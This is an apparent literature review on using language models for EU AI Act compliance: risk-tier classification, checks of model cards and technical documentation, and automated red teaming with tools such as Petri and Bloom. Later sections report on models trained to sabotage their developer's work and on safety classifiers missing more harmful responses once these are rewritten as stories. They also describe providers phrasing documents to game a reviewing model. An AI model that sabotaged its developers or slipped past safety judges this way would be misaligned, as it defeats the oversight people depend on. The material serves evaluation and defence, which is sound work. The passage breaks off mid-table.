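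But the form doesn't mention that the tool also rates every recruiter each month on how strict and consistent they are. Rating staff like this is profiling, which rules out the exemption, so the tool is high-risk. The draft contains a very similar example, in which a recruitment checker meets the condition on deviations but loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters.

Other small changes to the description would also affect the result:

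| What the tool does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Flags completed decisions and explains why | Exempt |
| Also rates each recruiter | High-risk, because it profiles people |
| Flags candidates while the recruiter is still deciding | High-risk, because the human assessment isn't complete |
| Proposes a different shortlist | High-risk, because it makes a new assessment |

The recruiter ratings are easy to miss because they have nothing to do with the job applicants. The manager would probably enter "applicants" as the people affected, and a model checking whether the tool profiles applicants would correctly conclude that it doesn't. A reviewing model can't work out from the form that the ratings exist, but whenever someone claims an exemption, it can ask whether the tool evaluates any individual, including the staff who use it. The Commission wants the conditions for exemption read narrowly,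 so if nobody can answer, the safer provisional tier is high-risk.

### Single prompts

The earliest tests, two 2024 studies involving Nokia Bell Labs, used single prompts and GPT-4, a model now long out of date. For *ExploreGen*, GPT-4 listed 138 uses of facial recognition. A second prompt gave it the Act's text and told it to act as an experienced judge and classify each use. It classified 10 uses as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Three compliance experts reviewed each classification, and the model's label matched the majority view 94.5% of the time.

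That figure probably overstates how well the model did, because the experts saw its label and justification before giving their own view. The experts agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49), and Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have defaulted to the model's label. The researchers had planted one obvious error, a banned use labelled low-risk, but reviewers who missed it could remain in the study if they passed two simpler attention checks.

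Some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct answers. It rated face verification of bank customers as low-risk. Reviewers objected that fraud was likely, but the Act excludes verification from the high-risk category. The model also rated identifying suspects in recorded video as high-risk. Two reviewers thought this use was banned and the third thought it was low-risk, but the ban covers only real-time identification, so the model was probably right.

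The other study, *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), covered 138 uses of mobile and wearable devices. Two of the researchers classified the uses by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 85%. In all the remaining cases, the model had classified a high-risk use as low-risk. These errors involved vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, and critical infrastructure. The model missed about 21 of the 80 uses the researchers counted as high-risk, or roughly a quarter. An organisation that let the model close low-risk cases would have closed all of these without further review.

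Nine people with legal backgrounds then reviewed the same labels, three to each use, and could see the model's answers. This time the majority agreed with the model on 93% of uses, although all three reviewers agreed with each other on only 48%. Agreement with the model may have been higher because the reviewers saw its answers first, or because they were different people.

The researchers' labels are also open to question. They relied partly on proposed amendments to the Act and counted unlocking a phone with one's face as high-risk, which the final Act does not. Some of the 21 misses may therefore not be misses under current law.

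### Retrieval on 339 invented scenarios

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, published in March 2026, has more cases and reports results for each tier. Davvetas and colleagues drew flowcharts of the Act's rules and used them to prompt the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to write 339 scenarios. They then tested Mistral Small 3.2 with a program that retrieved relevant articles for each scenario.

The main measure is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either precision or recall is low. The last column below converts recall into approximate counts.

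| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correctly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 62 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 76 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 74 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 29 |

The model identified about 76 of the 86 high-risk cases. It rated about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk cases too high, and the precision figures imply that it put more than 50 of those in the limited tier.

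The harm from these errors depends on which cases the organisation lets the model close. If the model closes only cases rated minimal, it closes about 30 and gets about one wrong. This is safe but leaves people to read more than 300 of the 339 cases. If the model also closes cases rated limited, it closes about 175, which could include up to 18 of the 156 banned or high-risk uses. The true number may be lower, because some of the 18 may be banned uses that the model rated high-risk, or the reverse, and a person would still see those.

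The poor result on minimal-risk cases partly reflects how the test works. To choose that tier, the model has to conclude that no other rule applies. A retrieval program makes that harder because it returns the closest articles even when none is relevant. The benchmark also treats "limited" as a separate tier, which the Act does not. It bases that tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems.

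The good results on banned and high-risk cases may not carry over to real intake forms. The instructions for writing banned scenarios included the text of Article 5 and required a clear violation. One scenario describes a shop's "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges people "without their conscious awareness", and gives its type as "Subconscious influence engine", which no vendor would write about its own product. The scenarios also reuse the law's vocabulary, which helps a program that searches for similar passages. They were already split into fields, so the model being tested never had to notice that a fact was missing.

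The answer counted as correct for each scenario is the tier that the generating model was asked to write for. The researchers checked some of the output themselves, but say that legal experts still need to validate it. They found doubtful cases, such as a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which was labelled high-risk but might be banned. Such labels could make the scores too low or too high.

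A stronger model might do much better. Davvetas and colleagues call their test a showcase and deliberately kept the set-up simple. They told the model to consider a detailed list of legal and ethical issues but to reply with a single word. Such replies are easy to score but give a human reviewer no reasoning to check.

### Expert questions in the 2026 challenge

The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge used stronger models and questions that experts had written or edited. Most of the questions were not about assigning a tier, so the results are only indirect evidence about classification. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes the challenge, in which the company regenold put 110 open-ended questions to five specialised assistants, four from companies and one from a university lab. The company compared them with three general-purpose baselines: GPT-5.5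 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts from the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search.

Each question had up to five criteria, such as naming a certain condition or duty. In the easy mode, the system simply answered the question. In the hard mode, the question came after a long conversation, and the user then said the answer might be wrong and asked again. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a system met every criterion.

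| System | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines in the overall ranking. That ranking also counts speed, tone, brevity and the quality of references, which account for much of the two products' lead. Pharos Labs, for example, cited far fewer unnecessary provisions than the others. On correct answers alone, GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval roughly tied with them in the easy mode and came first in the hard mode. An organisation choosing a reviewing model should therefore not assume that a specialised product is more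 accurate about the law. Shorter answers and precise references still save reviewers time.

GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers met the criteria. A person checked 50 of its judgements, about half of them chosen because GPT-5.4 had failed the answer or had given different verdicts when asked again. The reviewer agreed with all 50. In two cases the judge's three runs had disagreed, and picking the other verdict in both would have lowered agreement to 96%.

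This is reassuring, but with only 50 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6% even with no disagreements. Fifteen of the 50 judgements were about tone, which almost every answer passed. The judge also checked only the points on its list, so an answer could meet every criterion and still contain a false statement about the law.

The most common failures involved the exemptions in Article 6(3). One question was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. Another was the same question about a system that detects patterns in decisions. The expected answer to both was a clear no, and the criteria specifically excluded "not necessarily". The tested systems failed in 45 of 48 judgements on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second.

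Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" is in fact the better answer, because either kind of system is high-risk if it profiles people. A flat "no" would have put Harrow's second tool in the wrong tier. But that answer is useful for triage only if the model also identifies which fact would determine the tier.

The systems made a more serious mistake about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply. The contractor licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Under Article 25, this makes the contractor the system's provider, with the duties in Article 16. The contractor also uses the system, so it has a deployer's duties under Article 26. The systems failed the criterion on both sets of duties in 39 of 48 judgements. For example, the answer from Pharos Labs covered the provider's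 duties but left out the deployer's.

Mistaking an organisation's role can give it the wrong list of duties even when the tier is correct. The form used to describe a scenario can cause this mistake. For example, the instructions for the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* allow only "provider" or "deployer" as the role, so a scenario cannot describe a company that is both.

The challenge also shows how quickly stored legal text goes out of date. Its questions cover the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment postponed the high-risk duties and added a ban. A retrieval system that uses the original text could score well on the challenge but give today's users the wrong deadline.

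### Questions that people and models find hard

A decision tree avoids mistakes in combining the rules, but someone still has to answer its questions correctly. Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees of a large industrial company apply their tree to real projects, then had another 67 use it alone. Twenty-one of those 67 said they had trouble with some of the questions.

The question about regulated products was the hardest. To answer it, people had to know whether any of 20 product laws covers their system and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Many also struggled with the term "safety component", which the Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently. When asked about banned practices, several people considered possible misuse, although the question was about the system's intended purpose.

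The study recorded behaviour and confidence but did not check the answers against an answer key, so the 46 people who reported no trouble may still have been wrong. For example, someone who knows the machinery definition of "safety component" could apply it to the AI Act without noticing that the Act defines the term differently. The researchers saw several people misclassify their systems, and some carried on with an answer they were unsure of.

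People used explanations and worked examples most, while links to the legal text helped them little. Only 6 of the 67 clicked on an expert's contact details, although people rated having an expert to contact very highly. An organisation that relies on staff to ask for help when they need it may therefore hear from few of them.

In IBM's *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024), a user describes an intended use, and a model drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire for the user to check. The tool then links the answers to possible risks, rates each risk high, medium or low, and suggests tests and safeguards. These ratings are not legal tiers, but a decision tree needs the same questionnaire step.

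The researchers tested this step on 42 descriptions written by a language model, with answers that people had checked. They used Granite 3 8B, a small IBM model.

| Type of question | No examples | With worked examples | User picks from a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | Not tested |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

Worked examples helped both the model and the employees. The shortlist figures are less impressive than they look, because an answer appears to count as correct whenever the right option is on the list, and someone still has to choose that option.

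*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools for similar work. Organisations can add their own questionnaires and risk definitions, and a model drafts answers and selects the risks that seem relevant to a use. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so an organisation would have to test the tools on its own cases.

The published results can't show which of the three designs is most accurate, because each study used different cases and models. The designs differ more clearly in how easily a reviewer can find a mistake. With a tree, the reviewer can see which answer led to the tier and change that answer, whereas a single prompt or retrieval requires following the model's whole explanation, which may not reflect how it chose the tier.

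But small errors add up in a decision tree. If a model answers each of eight questions correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 78% of the time. Not every error changes the tier, but a wrong "no" to the question about Annex III ends the search for high-risk uses before the model reaches the question about profiling. IBM's test included a yes-or-no question about whether the use involves personal information, which is part of deciding whether a system profiles people. Even with worked examples, the model got about one in five of the test's yes-or-no questions wrong.

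## Reviewing model cards and technical documentation

When a deployment's risk tier requires documentation, someone has to read it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking one high-risk system against the EU AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. A language model can read the documentation much faster, but how far an organisation can rely on the result depends on whether it asked the model to check that the required information is present, that it is adequate, or that it is true.

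Presence means the required information is in the document. Adequacy means the system, as described, would meet the requirement. Truth means the description matches the system. Suppose the vendor of Harrow Freight's CV tool writes, "We tested the tool on 4,000 CVs and found no bias." The information on bias testing is present. Whether the test was adequate depends on details such as which groups the vendor compared. Whether the statement is true depends on whether the vendor ran the test and what it found.

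A reader can tell from the text alone whether the required information is present. The text often helps the reader judge whether what it describes is adequate, because an honest provider describes weaknesses that can be compared with the law. But the reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is true, because a provider can write that it ran a test whether or not it did. Researchers have tested language models directly on judging adequacy, but the best evidence on how well they check truth comes from the related task of checking software against its documentation.

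### Checking that the information is there

To check that the required information is present, a reviewer turns the legal list of contents into questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) does this for Annex IV of the Act, which sets out what technical documentation must contain. The provider uses the checklist to record the system's intended purpose, its own name, how the current version relates to earlier ones, and whether interactions with other hardware or software could affect compliance. A reviewing model can answer each question by quoting the relevant passage or reporting that it found none, and a person can quickly check the quotation.

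Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a program that scores public documentation on AI models in a similar way. Their scorecard draws on Annex IV and has eight sections:

| Section | Points | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception, bias |
| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety |
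| Model details | 15 | Version, architecture, release date |
| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Uses, users, out-of-scope uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Formats and length limits |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, software, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Safeguards |

These sections divide into 36 items. For each item, the program searches the web for passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models independently label the coverage "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The program takes the majority label for each item and adds up the weighted points. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

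Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucinations and child safety, each worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50 models. The documents lost 148 of the 200 points for deception, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety.

Mamirov and colleagues also analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) likewise found that cards consistently describe data and results but include less about how developers keep a model accurate over time. That is a serious gap for a deployment review because the organisation may use the system for years.

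These checks cost little, but they may be inaccurate. The researchers validated the program by running it on many kinds of models, which shows that it can process varied documents, but not that its labels match a careful reader's. "Absent" may also mean that the program failed to find the information. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined how six cards from one publisher presented the claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The evidence was the same for all six, but only three made the claim in a sentence. Two put scores side by side, and one gave the claim only in a table cell. A model searching only for sentences would have missed half of these claims. Organisations can avoid some of these errors by giving the model the complete file and requiring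 vendors to use a fixed template.

A total score can also hide the omission that matters most. Tests for fairness and bias count for 3 of the 100 points, so the maker of a CV-screening tool could leave them out and still score 97%. For triage, it is safer to list the items each kind of deployment must document and escalate any file that lacks one, whatever its total score.

### Judging whether the system would comply

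Little real technical documentation is public, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write their test material. The model worked in three stages:

1. It invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, assessing students, monitoring exams, recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and emergency dispatch.
2. For each system, it took one of five articles of the Act and devised subtle ways in which the system could breach it. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
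3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation that revealed the relevant facts without commenting on whether they were legal.

The result was 120 excerpts, 15 for each use. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach, but relied on legal experts for the final labels. Three experts rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). The experts came from a team of two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student.

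The experts' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, which is moderate agreement. One excerpt about credit scoring, for example, received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom scored about 0.9 points too low on average and the other 0.6 points too high. Without their ratings, alpha would have been 0.79. Differences in strictness therefore explained more of the disagreement here than among the HealthBench physicians.

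Ten models then rated the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article in the prompt. The table compares each model's ratings with the three experts' median rating.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as experts | Above experts | Below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
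| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the expert median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. It also beat all three annotators on the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model could replace a human rater. GPT-5 and Grok 4 beat two of the three, and the other seven models beat none.

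The weakest model, o3 mini, was also the most lenient, rating 65 excerpts above the expert median and 2 below it. Giving a 5 to a system that deserves a 4 would change little in practice, but giving a 4 to one that deserves a 2 could leave a breach undetected.

Choosing a model by kappa alone could mean choosing the more lenient one. GPT-4o has a higher kappa than o3, but it gave excerpts higher ratings than the experts did about twice as often as o3. An organisation that lets the model close files should probably prefer o3, because its errors mostly create extra work for reviewers.

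Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but also less accurate. With the standard instruction to be "rigorous but fair", its ratings averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. Asking for critical, harsh ratings reduced the gap to 0.13, but kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722 and the average error grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points. GPT-4o gave lower ratings but was no better at identifying which excerpts deserved them. Removing the text of the law reduced kappa more, to 0.654, and made the model more lenient.

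All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published results for them on this benchmark.

### Naming the exact gap

A provider can learn little from an overall rating about what to fix. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether software could identify the exact gap in compliance. The system reads answers to a compliance questionnaire, which are shorter than technical documentation but also come from the organisation under review. Fixed rules first search for words that suggest a gap, such as "partially" in the notes to an answer of "yes". A language model then sorts the answers that the rules can't.

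Two experts found 37 gaps in 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems. GPT-4o, given definitions of the gaps and a few examples, always identified the general area of the problem, such as logging or human oversight. But it found 24 of the 37 exact gaps, and more than half of the gaps it reported were wrong, for an F1 score of 0.533. A combination of rules and a model found 32, and one in five of the gaps it reported was wrong, for an F1 score of 0.831.

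The rules are most useful when the law sets a number. The Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, so the program only has to compare two figures, and it made no mistakes on this item. But the test was small, and GPT-4o is an old model. The researchers had also checked their list of gaps against real questionnaires about six kinds of AI, and the test also covered six kinds, so the rules may fit the test cases unusually well.

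Parts of the system also accept the provider's claims without checking them. "Not applicable" is accepted as an answer about fairness if the provider adds that its system uses no demographic data. This would be wrong for Harrow's CV tool, because surnames and graduation years can reveal an applicant's origin and age. In another step, a model deletes a suspected gap if a different answer clearly confirms that the safeguard exists. In early tests, this reduced false positives from 69% to 12%. But at aggressive settings it also deleted real gaps, and recall fell from 100% to 71%.

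### Risks that the provider never mentions

A reviewer also has to notice risks that are missing from the documentation. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this problem using privacy impact assessments, in which US federal agencies describe a system that handles personal information, list its privacy risks and explain how they will reduce them. The researchers collected 499 assessments and kept the 73 in which they could cleanly separate the description from the analysis. Five models read only the descriptions and listed up to ten risks and ten safeguards for each system. GPT-5.5 then compared their lists with the agencies' own.

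The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, had an F1 of 0.397 for risks and 0.423 for safeguards. It found about 42% of the risks the agencies listed. For comparison, the agency's analysis of a different, randomly chosen system scored 0.187 for risks, which is above zero because many assessments list the same general risks.

The models were much better at finding familiar risks. They missed security breaches and unauthorised access 30.5% of the time, but missed obstacles to seeing, correcting or challenging one's own data 91.2% of the time. The second kind of risk matters a great deal in many deployments, because people who can't challenge a decision have no way to expose a faulty system.

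These results are indirect evidence about models as reviewers, because the models wrote assessments instead of reviewing them. All five models were also small, and larger ones would probably find more risks. Some of their apparent errors may have been real risks that the agency had overlooked. But a model that misses a risk when writing an assessment may also miss its absence when reviewing one. The checklist should therefore include direct questions about appeals and corrections.

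The 73 assessments also contain 95 statements that the agency had identified no risk. A presence check would count each of these as an answer, although some may be wrong.

### One entry, from presence to truth

SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, one of the fictional systems in AIReg-Bench, predicts road hazards for city traffic centres. Its provider writes in the entry on training data that most of the data came from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports. As a result, the system's risk scores for incidents in under-sampled areas were 17% too low on average. The provider adjusted the model but couldn't fully correct the problem, and it added a warning for users.

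The entry does well on presence because the provider explains where the data came from, how experts labelled it, which areas lack data and what the bias check found. The provider omits only how much the adjustment helped, and one of the legal experts noticed the omission.

The three experts rated the entry's adequacy 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 3. The model's explanation was that the provider had documented the problem thoroughly but had not solved it, and that a warning may not be enough for a high-risk system. One of the experts gave much the same reason.

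Neither the experts nor the model could tell whether the figures were correct. To find out, a reviewer would have to count the incident reports from each district, recalculate the risk scores, and confirm that the version in use is the one that the provider adjusted. None of this is possible here, because GPT-4.1 mini invented the system and its figures. The experts also rated how plausible each excerpt in the benchmark was, and 276 of their 360 ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. A cheap model from 2025 could therefore invent systems and write test results for them that people with legal training mostly found credible.

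If SafeRoute's provider had instead written that the reports covered every district in proportion to its roads, the adequacy rating would almost certainly have been higher, although the system would have been just as unreliable in the suburbs. A review based only on text can therefore rate a dishonest provider above a candid one.

The benchmark can't measure how often this would happen. Its instructions ruled out breaches that consisted of lies or missing details, so that every breach would be a fault in the system itself. The kappa of 0.863 therefore shows how well a model can assess an honest and reasonably complete document.

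### Cards written by language models

Language models can also write or edit the documents under review. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents two tools, both tried on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template, while MCGenie writes a new card from the developer's files and papers.

The researchers told MCTidy to move text without adding any, and to write "Not available" where the original card had no relevant information. For the median card, it kept 93.8% of the information, but it added or misinterpreted something in about 10% of subsections. These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and on ethics, each of which had them in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy often expanded the list of intended users, and in ten cards it copied the template's description of the ethics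 section as if it were content. In another card, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer hadn't documented.

Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to correct. That is reasonable for a developer who can compare the new card with the old one. But a compliance reviewer may see only the new card, and the sections on intended users and ethics are among the most important in a risk review. The reviewer would have asked the developer about a blank section but may not question a paragraph of general assurances.

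MCGenie had to cite a file for everything it wrote. A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and the median card among the other 22 had one faulty subsection. These counts are uncertain because the jury was given only the files that each card cited, and the researchers didn't check the jury's verdicts by hand. The most common error was a mismatch between the card and its source. For example, the card for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper gave the audio input 80 frequency channels, as in the research paper, but the model's configuration file specifies 128. A reader could find this error by checking the configuration file, but not from the card alone.

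More complete cards may also be less faithful to their sources. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness when models wrote documentation from research papers. If this also holds for compliance files, a reviewing model that rewards completeness would tend to favour less faithful documents.

Agreement among several model-written cards isn't good evidence that they are accurate. When Zhang and colleagues had three small models draft the same cards, the sections on ethics were among the most similar. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources.

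### Documents written to pass review

Providers may also manipulate their documentation to "game" the reviewing model, as Marino and colleagues warn. This takes little technical skill. A provider can adopt the law's vocabulary, put something in every field, and revise the draft until its own language model scores it highly enough. A low score may lead the provider to fix a real gap, but some revisions change only the wording.

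Flattering paperwork has always been a problem for human reviewers, and a reviewing model's consistency, though one reason to use it, makes the problem worse. A phrasing that misleads the model once will probably work again, including for other providers that learn of it. Keeping the prompt secret offers limited protection because the legal requirements are public and providers can practise on similar models.

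### Asking for evidence that someone can check

A better defence is to require evidence for each important claim that a reviewer can check against logs, test results or the system itself. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checks into controls, which cover documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. It treats the two as complementary because controls establish who is accountable and tests show what the system does.

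Five of their seven robustness checks are tests, but all seven human oversight checks are controls. A reviewer can use documents to confirm that an oversight procedure exists, but not that staff follow it. Harrow's vendor might write that recruiters review every application, even though the logs show that they never open those marked "weak".

The same gap exists for AI models. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that a specification describes how a developer intends a model to behave, and that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models may depart from their specification.

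For Harrow's CV tool, the requests might look like this:

| Vendor's claim | Evidence to request | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings don't differ by sex | Individual test scores, with the version tested | Recalculate the difference and compare the version with the one on sale |
| Recruiters review every application | Usage logs from an existing customer | Count how many "weak" applications recruiters opened |
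| The vendor keeps logs for a year | Log entries from eleven months ago | Confirm that they exist and are complete |
| The tool ignores age | The list of inputs, and access to the tool | Change only the graduation year and compare the ratings |

A model can do much of this work, including recalculating results, searching logs and comparing documents with code. In *SciCoQA* (2026), for example, models had to list discrepancies between research papers and their code. The clearest results come from ordinary software. *CASCADE* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model reads a program's documentation and writes tests of the behaviour it describes. To help prevent false alarms, the model also writes another version of the code from the same documentation. On a set of real inconsistencies, 88% of the tool's reports were correct. The tool found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in widely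 used open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed 10 of them.

A function whose documentation describes its exact output is easier to test than a claim that a CV tool is fair. Systems built on language models are also harder to check by repeating a test, because their answers vary between runs. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that systems with retrieval may also draw on different background material each time. A reviewer therefore needs the original outputs and settings as well as the summary figures, and should repeat the test several times to see whether the results are similar.

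Evidence from the vendor can also be selective. A vendor might send the logs of its most careful customer, or the best of several test runs. The reviewer should choose which dates and customers the logs cover, and ask for every run of a test. Some vendors will refuse to protect privacy or trade secrets, and small ones may not have the records. In those cases, the reviewing model should mark the claim as "stated but not verified" and not count the requirement as met, so that the person who approves the tool can see which safeguards rest only on the vendor's word.

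## Testing a deployment with automated red teaming

Running a system provides evidence of its behavior that documents can't. In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. In automated red teaming, a language model does most of the testing.

Most published studies of automated red teaming test general-purpose chatbots and coding agents, not specific deployments such as a CV-screening tool. They therefore provide only indirect evidence of how well it would work in a compliance review.

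### How the loop works

Suppose Harrow Freight's CV tool comes with a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions and can look up their files. Harrow has instructed the assistant never to reveal anything about other applicants. An automated test of that rule has four steps:

1. A model writes situations in which the assistant might break the rule, such as an applicant asking how she compares with the others.
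2. The assistant responds, and the testing model plays the applicant for as many turns as the test needs.
3. A model judge reads the transcript and scores it against a description of the unwanted behaviour.
4. A program combines the scores, so that Harrow can rank the assistant against other systems or flag it for a person.

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, runs this loop. A researcher describes each situation in a short "seed instruction". An auditor model then plans a test, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested system calls. A judge scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Petri then shows a person the most worrying transcripts.

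Petri explores what might go wrong, while Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model works out what the behaviour involves, writes scenarios and runs them, then a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Harrow already has a specific rule to check, so Bloom would suit it better than Petri.

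Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri's third version and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

Combining the judge's scores can hide a failure that the judge caught. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on five models, including three they had trained to sabotage their developer's work. The audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. The judge scored individual acts of sabotage correctly in almost every case, but the average scores and the automatic summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. A person who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all three.

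The averages were less informative than usual because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than a normal commercial model. Still, a reviewing organisation should look at a system's worst transcripts as well as its average, especially if a single serious failure would be enough to stop the deployment.

### Agreement between the tools' judges and people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which is useful when a threshold decides what to flag. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the developers had refined the judge's prompt by studying these two models' mistakes. A high rank correlation also doesn't rule out uniform leniency. A judge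 that scored every transcript two points too low would still have a perfect correlation, but with a threshold of 7 it would miss every failure that deserved a 7 or an 8.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used a panel of three judge models from different companies for Petri. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the behaviour, which is moderate agreement. The study didn't compare the panel with people.

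*AURA-Eval* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of judges that decide whether an AI agent acted safely. The judges' most common verdict matched the human label on 66 of 84 samples, or 78.6%, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Across all the labels in the study, agreement with people was 76.5%, but it rose to 97.7% when all five judges gave the same answer. An organisation could therefore prioritise transcripts with split verdicts for human review.

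Many validations are too small to be very informative. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used ten transcripts per judge to test judges that look for agents doing more than the user asked. One judge disagreed with the human reviewer on three of its ten transcripts, and the researchers concluded that the reviewer had misread the rubric. They say that a check of this size can reveal a badly calibrated judge but can't measure its error rate precisely.

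### How often safety judges mislabel responses

Researchers have tested safety judges more thoroughly on single chatbot responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four widely used judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful responses, Llama Guard 3 missed 4%, the HarmBench classifier missed 12% and ShieldGemma missed 50%. The judges wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless responses.

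The researchers then had a model rewrite the responses as stories without changing what they disclosed. People gave the rewritten versions the same labels as before, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell slightly. A judge's error rate can therefore depend on the tested system's writing style, which differs between deployments.

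In ordinary testing, far fewer than half of responses are failures. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 as harmful. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Recall | Precision |
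|---|---|---|---|---|
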